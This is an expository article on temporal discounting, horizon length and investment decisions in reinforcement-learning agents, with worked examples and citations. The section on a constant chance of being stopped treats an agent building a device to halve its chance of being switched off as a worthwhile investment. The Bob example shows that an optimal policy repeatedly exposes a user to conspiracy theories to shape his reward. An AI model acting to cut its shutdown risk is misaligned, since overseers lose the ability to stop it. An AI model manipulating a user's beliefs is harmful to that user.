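# Temporal discounting and horizon length in the objectives of AI agents

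## How an objective assigns weight to time

Temporal discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to model how people choose between money now and money later, and *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) credits the economist Paul Samuelson with the original model. Designers of AI agents use it to specify what an agent should pursue when its actions have effects at different times. Some rule of this kind is needed to decide whether ten units of output today are better than eleven next week, or whether a month is worth spending on preparation that makes the following year's work faster. Horizon length is how far into the future outcomes count at all.

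Both settings matter when judging whether an agent that seems to be wasting time really is. An agent may spend its first hours gathering resources, building tools or exploring, without producing any results on its task. Whether that time is wasted depends largely on how the agent's objective weighs later results against sooner ones.

### Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and feedback. The system, called an agent, repeatedly observes a situation, acts, and faces a new situation. Each round is one time step. A reward is the number an objective assigns to one time step. For example, a warehouse robot might receive 1 for each step in which it delivers a parcel and 0 for every other step. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. The objective combines the rewards from all time steps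 into one score, which can be used to rank policies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the standard form, in which the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over all possible chance outcomes.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that a sum of numerical rewards can express "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which this is true, and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes one of them. Preferences that obey the usual axioms of rational choice under risk fit a plain sum only if they also satisfy an additivity axiom, which requires, roughly, that a stretch of rewards adds the same amount to the score whatever came before it. Where additivity fails, the objective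 needs a second signal that multiplies later rewards. The simplest such multiplier is a constant discount factor, which shrinks all later rewards by the same proportion at every step.

### Weights and a cut-off

Suppose an agent must choose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 in ten years. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) give language models choices like this and score each option by multiplying its reward by a weight that depends on its delay. The $100,000 scores higher if its weight is more than a fifth of the weight on the $20,000. If a deadline limits the objective to outcomes within five years, the $100,000 contributes nothing, however patient the agent is within that period. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call it incoherent to choose an action that cannot have any effect by the deadline.

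An objective over time needs a discount function and a horizon. The discount function, d(k), gives the weight of a reward that lies k steps away. The objective horizon is the time after which outcomes no longer count, and it may be infinite. It is useful to keep the two separate because they can behave differently as time passes, although the cut-off could be included in the discount function by setting every later weight to zero. Weights usually depend on delay, so a reward ten steps ahead gets the same weight at any time, whereas a cut-off is often a fixed date, with fewer steps remaining before it as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call a discount function that depends only on delay a sliding discount function, and they generalise it to functions that change with the agent's age.

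*Generalised Discount Functions* gives two reasons why designers discount rewards: to control how much distant rewards matter, and to keep the total finite. Without discounting, a reward of 1 per step forever and a reward of 2 per step forever both add up to infinity, so their sums cannot be used to rank them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that a finite horizon removes this problem without discounting, because a finite number of bounded rewards has a finite total.

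In the table, r(k) is the reward k steps from now and T is the last step that counts.

| Objective | Weight d(k) | Quantity to maximise, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted, finite horizon | 1 up to T, then 0 | r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T) |
| Exponential, finite horizon | γᵏ up to T, then 0 | r(0) + γ r(1) + … + γᵀ r(T) |
| Exponential, infinite horizon | γᵏ | r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … |
| Hyperbolic, finite horizon | 1/(1 + ck) up to T, then 0 | r(0) + r(1)/(1 + c) + … + r(T)/(1 + cT) |
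| Average reward, infinite horizon | equal weight on every step | the limit of [r(0) + … + r(T)]/(T + 1) as T grows |

A reward's weight is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Some papers call γ the discount rate, but that name is better kept for δ = −ln γ, the speed at which the weight falls. An agent that discounts little has δ near 0 and γ near 1. In hyperbolic discounting, a constant c sets how steeply the weights fall. Hyperbolic discounting can lead an agent to make plans that it later abandons. In an example from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), an agent buys a gym membership in order to exercise and then prefers to go home. An average-reward objective uses the long-run reward per step, so it ignores anything that happens only finitely many times.

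A discount function can represent uncertainty about when an activity will end, rather than impatience. Suppose an agent doesn't discount future rewards, but the activity may stop at any moment, and let d(k) be the chance that it is still going after k steps. The agent's expected total reward is then the same d-weighted sum that a discounting agent would maximise. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) proves this equivalence for general discount functions. The equivalence relies on the stopping time being random and outside the agent's control. An agent that can lower the chance of stopping faces a different problem, because its actions also change the weights d(k).

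Making an agent more patient, by raising its discount factor γ, does not always push its choice in one direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two small forks in which the agent picks a left or a right branch. In one, the best branch changes once, at γ = 0.5. In the other, left is best for very small and very large γ, and right is best in between. Simple numbers reproduce the second pattern. If the left branch gives a reward of 1 now and 4 after two steps, and the right branch gives 4.5 after one step, then left scores 1 + 4γ² and right scores 4.5γ. Left is better when γ is below about 0.30 or above about 0.82, and right is better in between.

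Moving the cut-off can also reverse a choice. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that may expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob's reward at each step reflects his state of mind at that step. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it converts him, and each later exposure scores +100. Exposing Bob is a loss over a single step, but the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to expose him every time.

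### Four meanings of "horizon"

An agent's objective horizon is how far into the future outcomes count toward its objective. Researchers also use "horizon" for how far ahead an agent computes, how long a training run lasts before it resets, and how hard a task a system can manage. These can easily differ for the same agent, and confusing them leads to bad inferences about what the agent is trying to achieve.

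Planning depth is the number of steps ahead that an agent computes, regardless of how many steps its objective counts. Suppose an agent with twenty steps left and an undiscounted objective must choose between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 3 immediately and nothing more. The right door gives nothing for four steps and 10 on the fifth. If the agent computes only three steps ahead, it takes the left door and gets 3 when it could have had 10. A second agent computes all twenty steps, but its objective horizon is three steps. It also takes the left door, which is the correct choice under its objective. An observer could not tell the two agents apart from this choice alone, but could do so by giving both more computing power, because the first agent would switch to the right door and the second would not.

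*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines this precisely for undiscounted problems with a finite horizon. Its "effective planning window" is the smallest number of steps a planner can look ahead, ignoring all later rewards, and still choose optimally. In the example of the two doors, the window is five steps.

A planner can also use a different discount factor from the one in the objective that scores its results. In *POMRL* (2022), an agent plans with a model of the world estimated from data. When it has little data, it often scores better by planning with a lower γ than the objective's, because errors in the model affect long plans more. The best planning γ rises as data increases. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) likewise takes the total undiscounted reward of an episode as the goal, while the learning algorithm plans over a shorter horizon. A low γ in an agent's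 code is therefore weak evidence that its designers wanted it to give the future little weight.

An episode is the stretch of activity over which a training process adds up reward. Some episodes last a fixed number of steps, and others end when the agent reaches a final state, such as checkmate. An episode can last longer than the period over which rewards carry much weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports such a mismatch. Its agents learned to adjust the population size of a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds and mutates candidate solutions, on a toy problem. The standard setting, γ = 0.99, gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps, and many episodes ran longer than that. A reward 300 steps away keeps only about 5% of its weight at that setting. Performance fell as the effective horizon covered less of the episode.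 The paper conjectures that the mismatch caused the decline, which seems plausible, but the correlation cannot rule out that longer problems are harder for other reasons.

The remaining sense is now the most famous and has the least to do with objectives. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, uses "time horizon" to mean a level of task difficulty on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The researchers time human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, run an AI agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It does not measure how long an agent can act on its own, and METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed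 at several times faster than people do.

Human time is an uneven measure even of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

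The length of the tasks an agent can complete does not measure how its objective weights time. A simple maze-solving program with γ = 0.9999 has an effective horizon of 10,000 steps but cannot write software. A language model that can do a day's programming may have learned from an objective that gave no weight to anything after the program passed its tests. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also use the term "time horizon", but they mean the moment at which outcomes are assessed, which is close to the objective horizon and unrelated to task difficulty.

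### Waste

An action is wasteful relative to an objective if another policy available to the agent avoids that action and scores higher on the same objective. This definition follows Carroll and colleagues, who call a policy optimal only with respect to a chosen function that scores whole courses of events. Taking the left door was wasteful for the shallow planner because its own objective scored the right door 10 and the left door 3. The agent with the three-step horizon also took the left door, but this was not wasteful because no available policy that avoided the left door scored higher on that agent's objective.

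A policy's score is an expected value, so bad luck does not make a sound decision wasteful. A robot that carries a spare battery all year and never needs it may still have followed the best policy if, when it packed, a flat battery was likely enough and would have lowered its score enough.

An agent's use of resources looks wasteful when it scores badly on an observer's time weights, whether or not it scores badly on the agent's own. The technical literature can also judge agents by weights other than their own. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* uses the term "discounting bias" for the tendency of discounted objectives to favour short-term rewards. That tendency is a bias only if the real goal was the undiscounted total. If someone wants results sooner, the discounted agent is working as intended.

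### The workshop

For example, an agent in a workshop produces 1 unit per step, and its reward at each step equals its output. It can stop work once, for 10 steps, to build a tool. Its output is zero during those steps and 1.5 units per step from then on, because the tool never wears out or needs upkeep. The tool itself earns no reward. The agent knows all of this in advance.

If it starts building at once, it chooses between two streams of reward:

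- Keep working: 1 at every step.
- Build the tool: 0 at steps 0 to 9, then 1.5 at every step from step 10.

Building forgoes 10 units of output, then adds half a unit at each later step. A supervisor who counts only the first ten steps sees 10 units without building and none with it, so building looks wasteful. The agent's objective may count a hundred steps or all of them, and it may discount later steps steeply or hardly at all. With no risk, wear or rivals, the choice depends only on how much weight each step gets and how many steps are counted.

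## Exponential discounting

Exponential discounting gives a reward k steps away a weight of γᵏ, so each extra step of delay removes the same fraction of the remaining weight. At γ = 0.99, that fraction is 1%, whether the delay grows from 0 steps to 1 or from 500 to 501.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The usual summary of an agent's patience is its effective horizon, the sum of all the weights, S = 1 + γ + γ² + … Multiplying by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, the same sum without the first term. Subtracting leaves S − γS = 1, so S = 1/(1 − γ). A discounting agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever therefore gets the same score as an undiscounted agent that receives 1 per step for 1/(1 − γ) steps and then nothing.

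The half-life is the delay at which a reward has half its undiscounted weight. Solving γᵏ = 1/2 gives k = ln 2/(−ln γ), or ln 2/δ, where δ = −ln γ is the discount rate.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon of 100 steps, and it takes about 300 steps to cover 95% of the weight. A reward 500 steps away outweighs an immediate reward of 1 if it is larger than about 152.

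Small changes in γ can have large effects. Moving from 0.95 to 0.99 lengthens the effective horizon from 20 steps to 100. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans only for reward with one that also values information about the hidden state of its world. On two tasks that call for several observations before a decision, the information-seeking agent succeeded more often at γ = 0.99, by 7 and 22 percentage points. At γ = 0.9 the two agents behaved identically, because discounting had shrunk the value of later observations too much to justify the earlier ones. The paper describes the change in behaviour between 0.95 and 0.99 as sharp, though it tested no value in between.

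*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* uses "effective horizon" in a second sense, as a measure of how much experience an algorithm needs to solve an undiscounted problem.

### Steps, seconds and tokens

A discount factor is hard to interpret without knowing how long each step lasts. Suppose an agent takes one step per second with γ = 0.99. A reward one minute away is 60 steps ahead, so its weight is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. A second agent with the same γ takes one step per minute, so it gives that reward a weight of 0.99. The weight of a future reward halves with every 69 seconds of delay for the first agent and every 69 minutes for the second.

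The discount factor for a new step length is the old γ raised to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. If engineers speed up the one-second agent to ten steps per second, they must increase γ from 0.99 to about 0.999 to keep its discounting the same in clock time. If they leave γ alone, the agent discounts future rewards ten times as fast, even though nobody has edited its objective. A fast agent needs a γ extremely close to 1 to give much weight to distant rewards. One that acts every second and gives half weight to a reward a day away has γ ≈ 0.999992.

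Half-lives convert exactly between step lengths, but effective horizons convert only approximately. An agent with a discount factor of 0.55 per minute has an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of 2.2 minutes, or about 130 seconds. When time is measured in seconds, the same agent has an effective horizon of 100 seconds. The figures differ because counting in minutes gives the whole first minute full weight.

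An environment that often stays unchanged from one step to the next also lowers an agent's effective discount factor. Suppose that at each step the situation stays the same with probability α, whatever the agent does. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) prove in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent with discount factor γ′ then ranks policies exactly as it would without these pauses if its discount factor were γ′(1 − α)/(1 − γ′α). For γ′ = 0.99 and α = 0.9, the equivalent discount factor is about 0.91.

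Steps need not correspond to clock time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each token, a word fragment that a language model generates, as a step. Its training method reduces the reward for a correct answer with each reasoning token that precedes it, but does not discount tokens used for formatting or presenting the final answer. The discount factor therefore penalizes longer reasoning, and the same chain of reasoning would receive the same penalty on a slow computer as on a fast one.

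### Finite totals

If every reward lies between 0 and some maximum Rmax, the discounted total cannot exceed Rmax/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step forever totals 100 and a reward of 2 per step forever totals 200, so discounting ranks two streams that undiscounted sums could not.

If reward has no maximum, an agent that can compound its resources without limit may have an infinite total reward even though it discounts. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) discusses a case in which consumption can grow by a factor α every period, and utility (the economist's counterpart of reward) is consumption raised to a power s. The total is finite only if γαˢ is below 1, which means that the weights must shrink faster than utility grows. Suppose an agent's resources grow by 2% per step and γ = 0.99. If its reward equals its resources,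 each weighted reward is about 1% larger than the one before, so the total is infinite. If its reward is the square root of its resources, each weighted reward is very slightly smaller than the one before, and the total is finite.

Requiring a finite return also does little to determine γ. If rewards are bounded, any γ below 1 guarantees a finite return, and so does any other schedule of weights with a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights of the form 1/(1 + ck) do not, because their sum grows without limit.

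### Plans that stay best

The exponential formula entered economics with little argument behind it. Fievet (2021) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson's 1937 paper was mainly an attempt to measure how much utility a person gets from income. To measure this, Samuelson imagined the person spreading spending over time and assumed that utility arriving at time t counts at e^(−πt) of its full value, where π is a constant (δ in the notation used here).

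Strotz (1955) gave a reason for the formula in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined someone who makes the best plan for future consumption and is free to revise it later, when nothing unexpected has happened. If the weights depend only on delay, the person will keep to the plan only if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as both come nearer. In Strotz's example, 1957 and 1958 must have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956. In discrete time, this means the ratio d(k+1)/d(k) must be equal for every k. If that ratio is γ and d(0) = 1, then d(k) = γᵏ.

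The result rules out every non-exponential function of delay, but it allows weights that depend on the date. Someone may value champagne on September 26 especially highly because it is their birthday. That extra value does not change as the day approaches, so it gives them no reason to change their plans. Time consistency also does not determine the discount rate, and it allows γ = 1, which means no discounting.

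The economist Tjalling Koopmans reached a related result from conditions on preferences between whole streams of consumption. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. Bleichrodt and colleagues later gave a cleaner version and repaired a flaw: Koopmans had applied his conditions to every possible stream, which limited how large utility could get without his intending it. In their version, three of the conditions do most of the work:

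- Stationarity: if two streams begin with the same item, removing it and moving everything else up by one period does not change which stream is better.
- Trade-off independence: how the agent trades today against tomorrow does not depend on what happens after tomorrow.
- Tail robustness: changes far enough in the future never overturn a strict preference between a stream and a constant level of consumption.

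These hold, together with some technical conditions, exactly when the agent maximises an exponentially discounted sum, and its preferences then determine a single γ. Stationarity concerns how an agent compares two streams from one moment, whereas time consistency concerns how its judgements at different moments compare. The two coincide when the agent applies the same delay-based weights at every date.

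This is a good argument for the exponential shape if one already accepts discounting, but it is less persuasive as an argument for discounting itself, because tail robustness comes close to assuming that the remote future matters little. Someone who thinks outcomes in the remote future should be able to determine a choice made today will reject tail robustness.

### A constant chance of being stopped

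A random stopping time acts like a discount function, and a constant chance of stopping gives exponential weights. Suppose an agent adds up rewards without discounting, but after every step there is a fixed chance h that someone switches it off for good. To collect the reward at step k it must survive k separate chances of being stopped, which happens with probability (1 − h)ᵏ. That reward therefore adds (1 − h)ᵏ r(k) to the expected total, and the whole expected total is

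r(0) + (1 − h) r(1) + (1 − h)² r(2) + …

If an agent has a constant probability h of stopping at each step, it discounts exponentially with γ = 1 − h. A 1% chance of stopping per step gives γ = 0.99. The effective horizon, 1/h, is the number of steps the agent can expect to complete. If the agent also discounts by a factor g, then γ = g(1 − h). If the agent is uncertain about h, its weights are no longer exponential, which is one way hyperbolic discounting can arise.

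An agent that can lower h, its chance of stopping at each step, has a reason to invest that a discounting agent lacks. Suppose two agents each earn 1 per step. The first discounts at 0.99 and faces no risk, while the second does not discount but has a 1% chance of stopping at each step. Both value their future at 100, and they would make the same choices about any investment that doesn't change the chance of stopping. Suppose each can then build a device that halves this chance but takes n steps to build, with no output until it is finished. The first agent gains nothing from the device and should refuse. The second would have an expected 200 steps ahead of it once the device was finished, so building is worth 0.99ⁿ × 200, compared with 100 for carrying on. It should be willing to spend up to 68 steps building. An observer who had inferred γ = 0.99 from the second agent's earlier choices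 would consider this a large waste.

### Does discounting belong in the objective?

Discounting is final when it is part of the objective itself, so that a reward counts for less just because it comes later. It is instrumental when the objective weights all times equally but the agent still favours the near future because of its beliefs, for example that it may not be around to receive later rewards. People disagree about whether a well-designed agent should have any final discounting.

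The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, whom Strotz quotes, wrote that "people of good sense will not discount the future except for uncertainty". For artificial agents, there is also an engineering argument against putting a fixed discount rate in the objective. Risk, predictability and the agent's influence over events all change with circumstances, but a fixed rate does not. A machine that does not age and has good backups has less reason than a person to prefer early rewards, but it will still prefer them if its designers copy a human discount rate into its objective. The designers may also count the same risk twice. If they set γ = 0.99 to allow for a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, and the agent's model of the world already includes that chance, the weights on future rewards fall by a factor of 0.99 × 0.99 per step. The effective horizon is then about 50 steps instead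 of the intended 100.

However, beliefs about risk may not supply enough discounting for an agent to plan sensibly over an endless future. Suppose a go player who will play forever can take a week off for a lesson that turns 1% of his losses into wins. Without discounting, he should take the lesson, because he gives up only a week of play and gains infinitely many wins. The same is true of every later lesson, so he never plays again. A yearly risk of death would solve this problem because it acts exactly like a discount factor, but uncertainty about how well he will play in future would not. An illness might make him worse or a breakthrough might make him better, but neither possibility reduces the value of a win in ten years.

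Strotz raised a similar difficulty for the view of the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey that all times should have equal weight. Strotz thought this view becomes meaningless if a fixed stock of goods has to be shared among endless future generations.

Some also argue that limited computing power itself produces discounting. A chess program that searches only a few moves ahead will take a pawn and miss the sacrifice that wins the game, as if it preferred early gains. But the program's objective is to win, and a win on move 50 is worth as much as a win on move 5. It makes the mistake because it doesn't plan far enough ahead. An agent with limited computing power can still take the future into account by using an estimate of the later steps that takes less computation, just as a student can judge that school will raise her income without simulating her career. Part of the disagreement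 is about whether "discounting" is the right word for neglecting what one has not computed.

On risk, the case for keeping discounting out of the objective seems stronger, because the agent offered the protective device makes the right choice only if it represents the chance of stopping as a fact about the world that it can change. The go player's problem is harder to dismiss. An agent that keeps lowering its risk of stopping may also lose the finite total that the risk had provided, and its designers then need either some final discounting or another way to compare infinite streams of reward.

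Instrumental and final discounting are hard to tell apart by watching choices, and research on people faces a similar problem. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time discounting and time preference*, found "spectacular variation" in the discount rates that different studies had inferred, and stressed the need to distinguish time preference itself from other influences on choices over time. With an artificial agent, an experimenter can at least vary its risk of being stopped. If the agent becomes more patient when that risk falls, some of its discounting was instrumental. Any impatience that remains when it believes there is no risk may be final, or may come from a planner that does not look far enough ahead.

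### Planning with a lower γ than the objective's

Jiang and colleagues explain why planners with little data, like those in *POMRL*, can score better with a lower discount factor than the objective's. They write γ_eval for the objective's discount factor and γ for the planner's.

They attribute this to overfitting, where a method with too much freedom fits chance patterns in its data. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. If there are no ties, the same policy is best whatever the transition probabilities between states, so errors in estimating them do no harm. As γ rises, more policies could be best under some set of transition probabilities, until almost every policy could be. A few unlucky observations can then make a bad policy look like the best one.

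For a problem with |S| situations and |A| actions, Jiang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − p the loss is no more than

Rmax [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2Rmax/(1 − γ)²] √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/p)/(2n))

n is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each situation, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best at the planning γ. The proof assumes known, nonnegative rewards. The first term bounds the loss from planning with a shorter horizon and equals Rmax times the difference between the two effective horizons. The second term bounds the loss from model error. With γ_eval = 0.99, lowering the planning γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from zero to 90 Rmax and cuts the second by a factor of at least 100. More data shrinks only the second term, so the best planning γ rises as data accumulates. Both terms are worst-case bounds, so they are useful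 for the direction of the effect but not its size.

To test whether the effect appears in practice, the researchers generated 1,000 small random problems with ten situations and two actions each, and set γ_eval to 0.99. They gave planners between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. The best planning γ rose with the amount of data in nearly all the problems, but its average stayed well below 0.99 at every amount. The random problems probably exaggerate how low γ can safely go. Each action in them leads at random to one of five situations, so the effects of a choice fade within a few steps and a short-sighted planner misses little. Such a planner would miss more in the workshop, where a tool yields reward only after ten idle steps.

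Another experiment in the paper bears on the argument about computing power. Its planner had an accurate model of a larger problem but could only sample possible futures from it. With 5,000 samples, a moderate planning depth gave the best results, and the best depth increased with 20,000 samples and again with 100,000. Limited computing made shorter planning worthwhile, even though the objective stayed the same.

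Later work mostly supports this account. The original proof left open how the number of policies that could be optimal grows with γ. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that it seems to grow gradually, whereas a sudden jump would have made γ a poor control. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a lower planning γ has a second benefit for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, because it is equivalent to being pessimistic about the model. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) tightens the bound on the loss from short-sighted planning, using a measure that falls to zero once raising γ further would not change the optimal policy.

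A single planning γ can't adjust for a model that is accurate in some states and poor in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) instead sets the horizon for each state according to how much model error builds up around it, and reports more efficient learning.

Some learning algorithms also fail when γ is too high. In one experiment in *Reward Tweaking*, a standard algorithm failed above γ = 0.99, although the task was finite. *Reward Tweaking* leaves γ low and changes the rewards so that a short-sighted learner pursues the long-term total. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400.

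If designers raise the planning γ as an agent's model improves, the agent will start making longer-term investments. It will appear to care more about the future, even though its objective has not changed.

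## When resources, preparation and side activity repay their cost

The workshop agent gives up 10 units of output to build its tool, then gains half a unit at every later step. The break-even discount factor is the value of γ at which the discounted gains equal the output given up. The agent should build the tool only if its γ is higher than that.

Comparing break-even points shows how patient an agent must be for different kinds of investment to be worthwhile. The calculations below assume an infinite horizon, since a deadline would leave late investments less time to produce returns. The agent ordinarily produces 1 unit per step and its reward equals its output, so continuing ordinary work has a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ).

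### Three break-even points

Suppose the agent has 20 units in stock. It can deliver them now for a reward of 20, or trade them for a machine that adds 1 unit to its output at every step after this one. The extra output is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). The trade breaks even when this equals 20, at γ = 20/21, or about 0.952. In general, trading C units for y more per step breaks even at γ = C/(C + y).

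Wear raises the break-even γ. A purchase can be justified at some γ below 1 only if its total gains before discounting exceed its cost. If the machine's extra output shrinks by 2% per step, the purchase breaks even at a γ of about 0.971. If it shrinks by 5%, the extra output adds up to exactly 20 before discounting, which only equals the machine's cost, so no γ below 1 justifies the purchase.

Preparation uses time instead of stock. If the agent builds the workshop tool, it produces nothing for 10 steps and then 1.5 units per step, which is worth 1.5γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). This beats ordinary work when 1.5γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, so γ must exceed about 0.960. For a project that takes n steps and then multiplies output by m, the break-even discount rate is δ = ln m / n. If the tool took 5 steps to build instead of 10, it would be worth building for an agent with twice the discount rate, with γ as low as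 0.922.

Side activity is time spent on something outside the task that may never help with it. Suppose an agent can stop work for 5 steps to test an unfamiliar technique, which has a 10% chance of permanently raising its output by 20%. On average, output per step after the test is 1.02 times what it was before. Testing is worthwhile when 1.02γ⁵ is greater than 1, so the discount factor γ must exceed about 0.996.

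These break-even points correspond to effective horizons of about 21 steps for the machine, 25 for the tool and 253 for the test. The test takes half as long as building the tool, but it breaks even only at a horizon about ten times as long because its expected gain is so small.

### The same spending at three discount factors

The table shows what agents with three different discount factors gain or lose from each kind of spending, in units of immediate reward. Ordinary work is worth 10 units at γ = 0.9, 50 at 0.98 and 1,000 at 0.999.

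| Spending | Break-even γ | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources: 20 units once for 1 more per step | 0.952 | −11.0 | +29.0 | +979 |
| Preparation: 10 idle steps for 50% more output | 0.960 | −4.8 | +11.3 | +485 |
| Side activity: 5 idle steps for a 10% chance of 20% more output | 0.996 | −4.0 | −3.9 | +14.9 |

The agent at 0.9 should refuse all three. The agent at 0.98 should buy the machine and build the tool, but not test the technique. The agent at 0.999 should do all three.

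Suppose an observer with a discount factor of 0.98 watches the agent with a discount factor of 0.999 test the technique. The test lowers the value of the agent's future output by about 8% under the observer's weights, but raises it by about 1.5% under the agent's. The observer and the agent agree on how long the test takes, its odds of success and the possible gain, and neither has made an arithmetic error. The time spent on the test is apparent waste, meaning that it is a loss under the observer's weights but not under the agent's.

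The result of the test will usually seem to support the observer, because nine times out of ten the technique fails and the agent loses five steps of output without gaining anything. At γ = 0.999, a failure loses only about 0.5% of the value of ordinary work, while a success adds about 19%.

If the agent can repeat the test, with the same 10% chance of success each time, the case for testing is the same after every failure. The break-even point is still 0.996, but an agent above it should keep trying until it succeeds. Success takes 50 steps on average, and about one run in eight would still have none after 100 steps. An observer of such a run would see an agent that had stopped its ordinary work and gained nothing, even though its policy was the best available and, at the start, was worth about 14% more than ordinary work.

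Side activity with no chance of a benefit is wasteful even for a patient agent. Five idle steps reduce discounted reward by about 4 units at γ = 0.9 and 5 units at γ = 0.999. The loss can look negligible as a percentage, because 5 units are a tiny share of a very patient agent's total.

### Paying for information

If a failure is evidence that the technique will never work, the case for repeating the test changes, because the agent is then testing partly to gain information. Choosing an option to learn about it is called exploration, and the standard model of it is the multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called "arms" after the levers of slot machines, and learns about an arm only by choosing it.

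For example, suppose the agent's usual method produces 1 unit per step. A new method has a 1% chance of producing 2 units per step and otherwise produces nothing, and one step of use reveals whether it works. The expected output of that trial step is only 0.02 units. But if the new method works, the agent can use it forever, and if it fails, the agent loses only one step of output. The trial is worthwhile if γ exceeds 0.98/0.99, or about 0.990.

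The Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins developed, turns this reasoning into a single number for each arm. Suppose the agent must pay a fixed charge each time it uses an arm and may stop whenever it likes. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) defines the index as the smallest charge at which the agent is indifferent between stopping at once and continuing to play.

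In the example, call the charge λ. The agent pays λ for the trial step and expects 0.02 units from it. If the method works, which has a 1% chance, the agent then gains 2 − λ at every later step. The agent is indifferent when

0.02 − λ + 0.01 × (2 − λ) × γ/(1 − γ) = 0

Solving for λ gives an index of 0.02/(1 − 0.99γ), which is about 0.18 at γ = 0.9, 0.67 at γ = 0.98 and 1.82 at γ = 0.999. The usual method has an index of 1, equal to its constant output, so only the agent with γ = 0.999 should try the new method.

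The survey *Reinforcement Learning* explains that an arm's index combines its expected payoff with the value of what the agent would learn by choosing it. At γ = 0, the new method's index is just its expected payoff, 0.02, because information has no value to an agent that ignores future rewards. As γ approaches 1, the index approaches 2, the value it would have if the method were certain to work.

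Gittins proved that always choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal when the horizon is infinite and discounting is exponential. The agent can calculate each arm's index without considering the other arms. *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (2016) calls the existence of such a policy remarkable and notes that it is specific to discounted objectives.

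Raising γ never lowers an arm's index. Under the best stopping rule, the agent continues with an arm only while it expects the remaining rewards to cover the charges. A higher γ gives those rewards more weight, so the agent will still accept any charge it accepted before. Adding rounds also never lowers the index when the objective counts a fixed number of rounds equally. In *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015), the index depends on the best stopping rule that fits into the remaining rounds, and adding rounds only adds more rules to choose from.

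*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) considers a choice between experimenting with an uncertain option and avoiding it for a sure payoff. The best strategy is to experiment whenever the uncertain option's index exceeds the sure payoff. Making the agent more patient by raising γ increases the index, so it can turn avoidance into experiment but never the reverse. If both options are uncertain, raising γ increases both indices, and either could end up higher.

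*Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that, for arms with normally distributed rewards, the index never falls as the agent's prior uncertainty about the arm increases. Given two arms with the same expected payoff, a patient agent should favour the one it knows less about. An observer who looked only at expected payoffs would see no reason for that preference.

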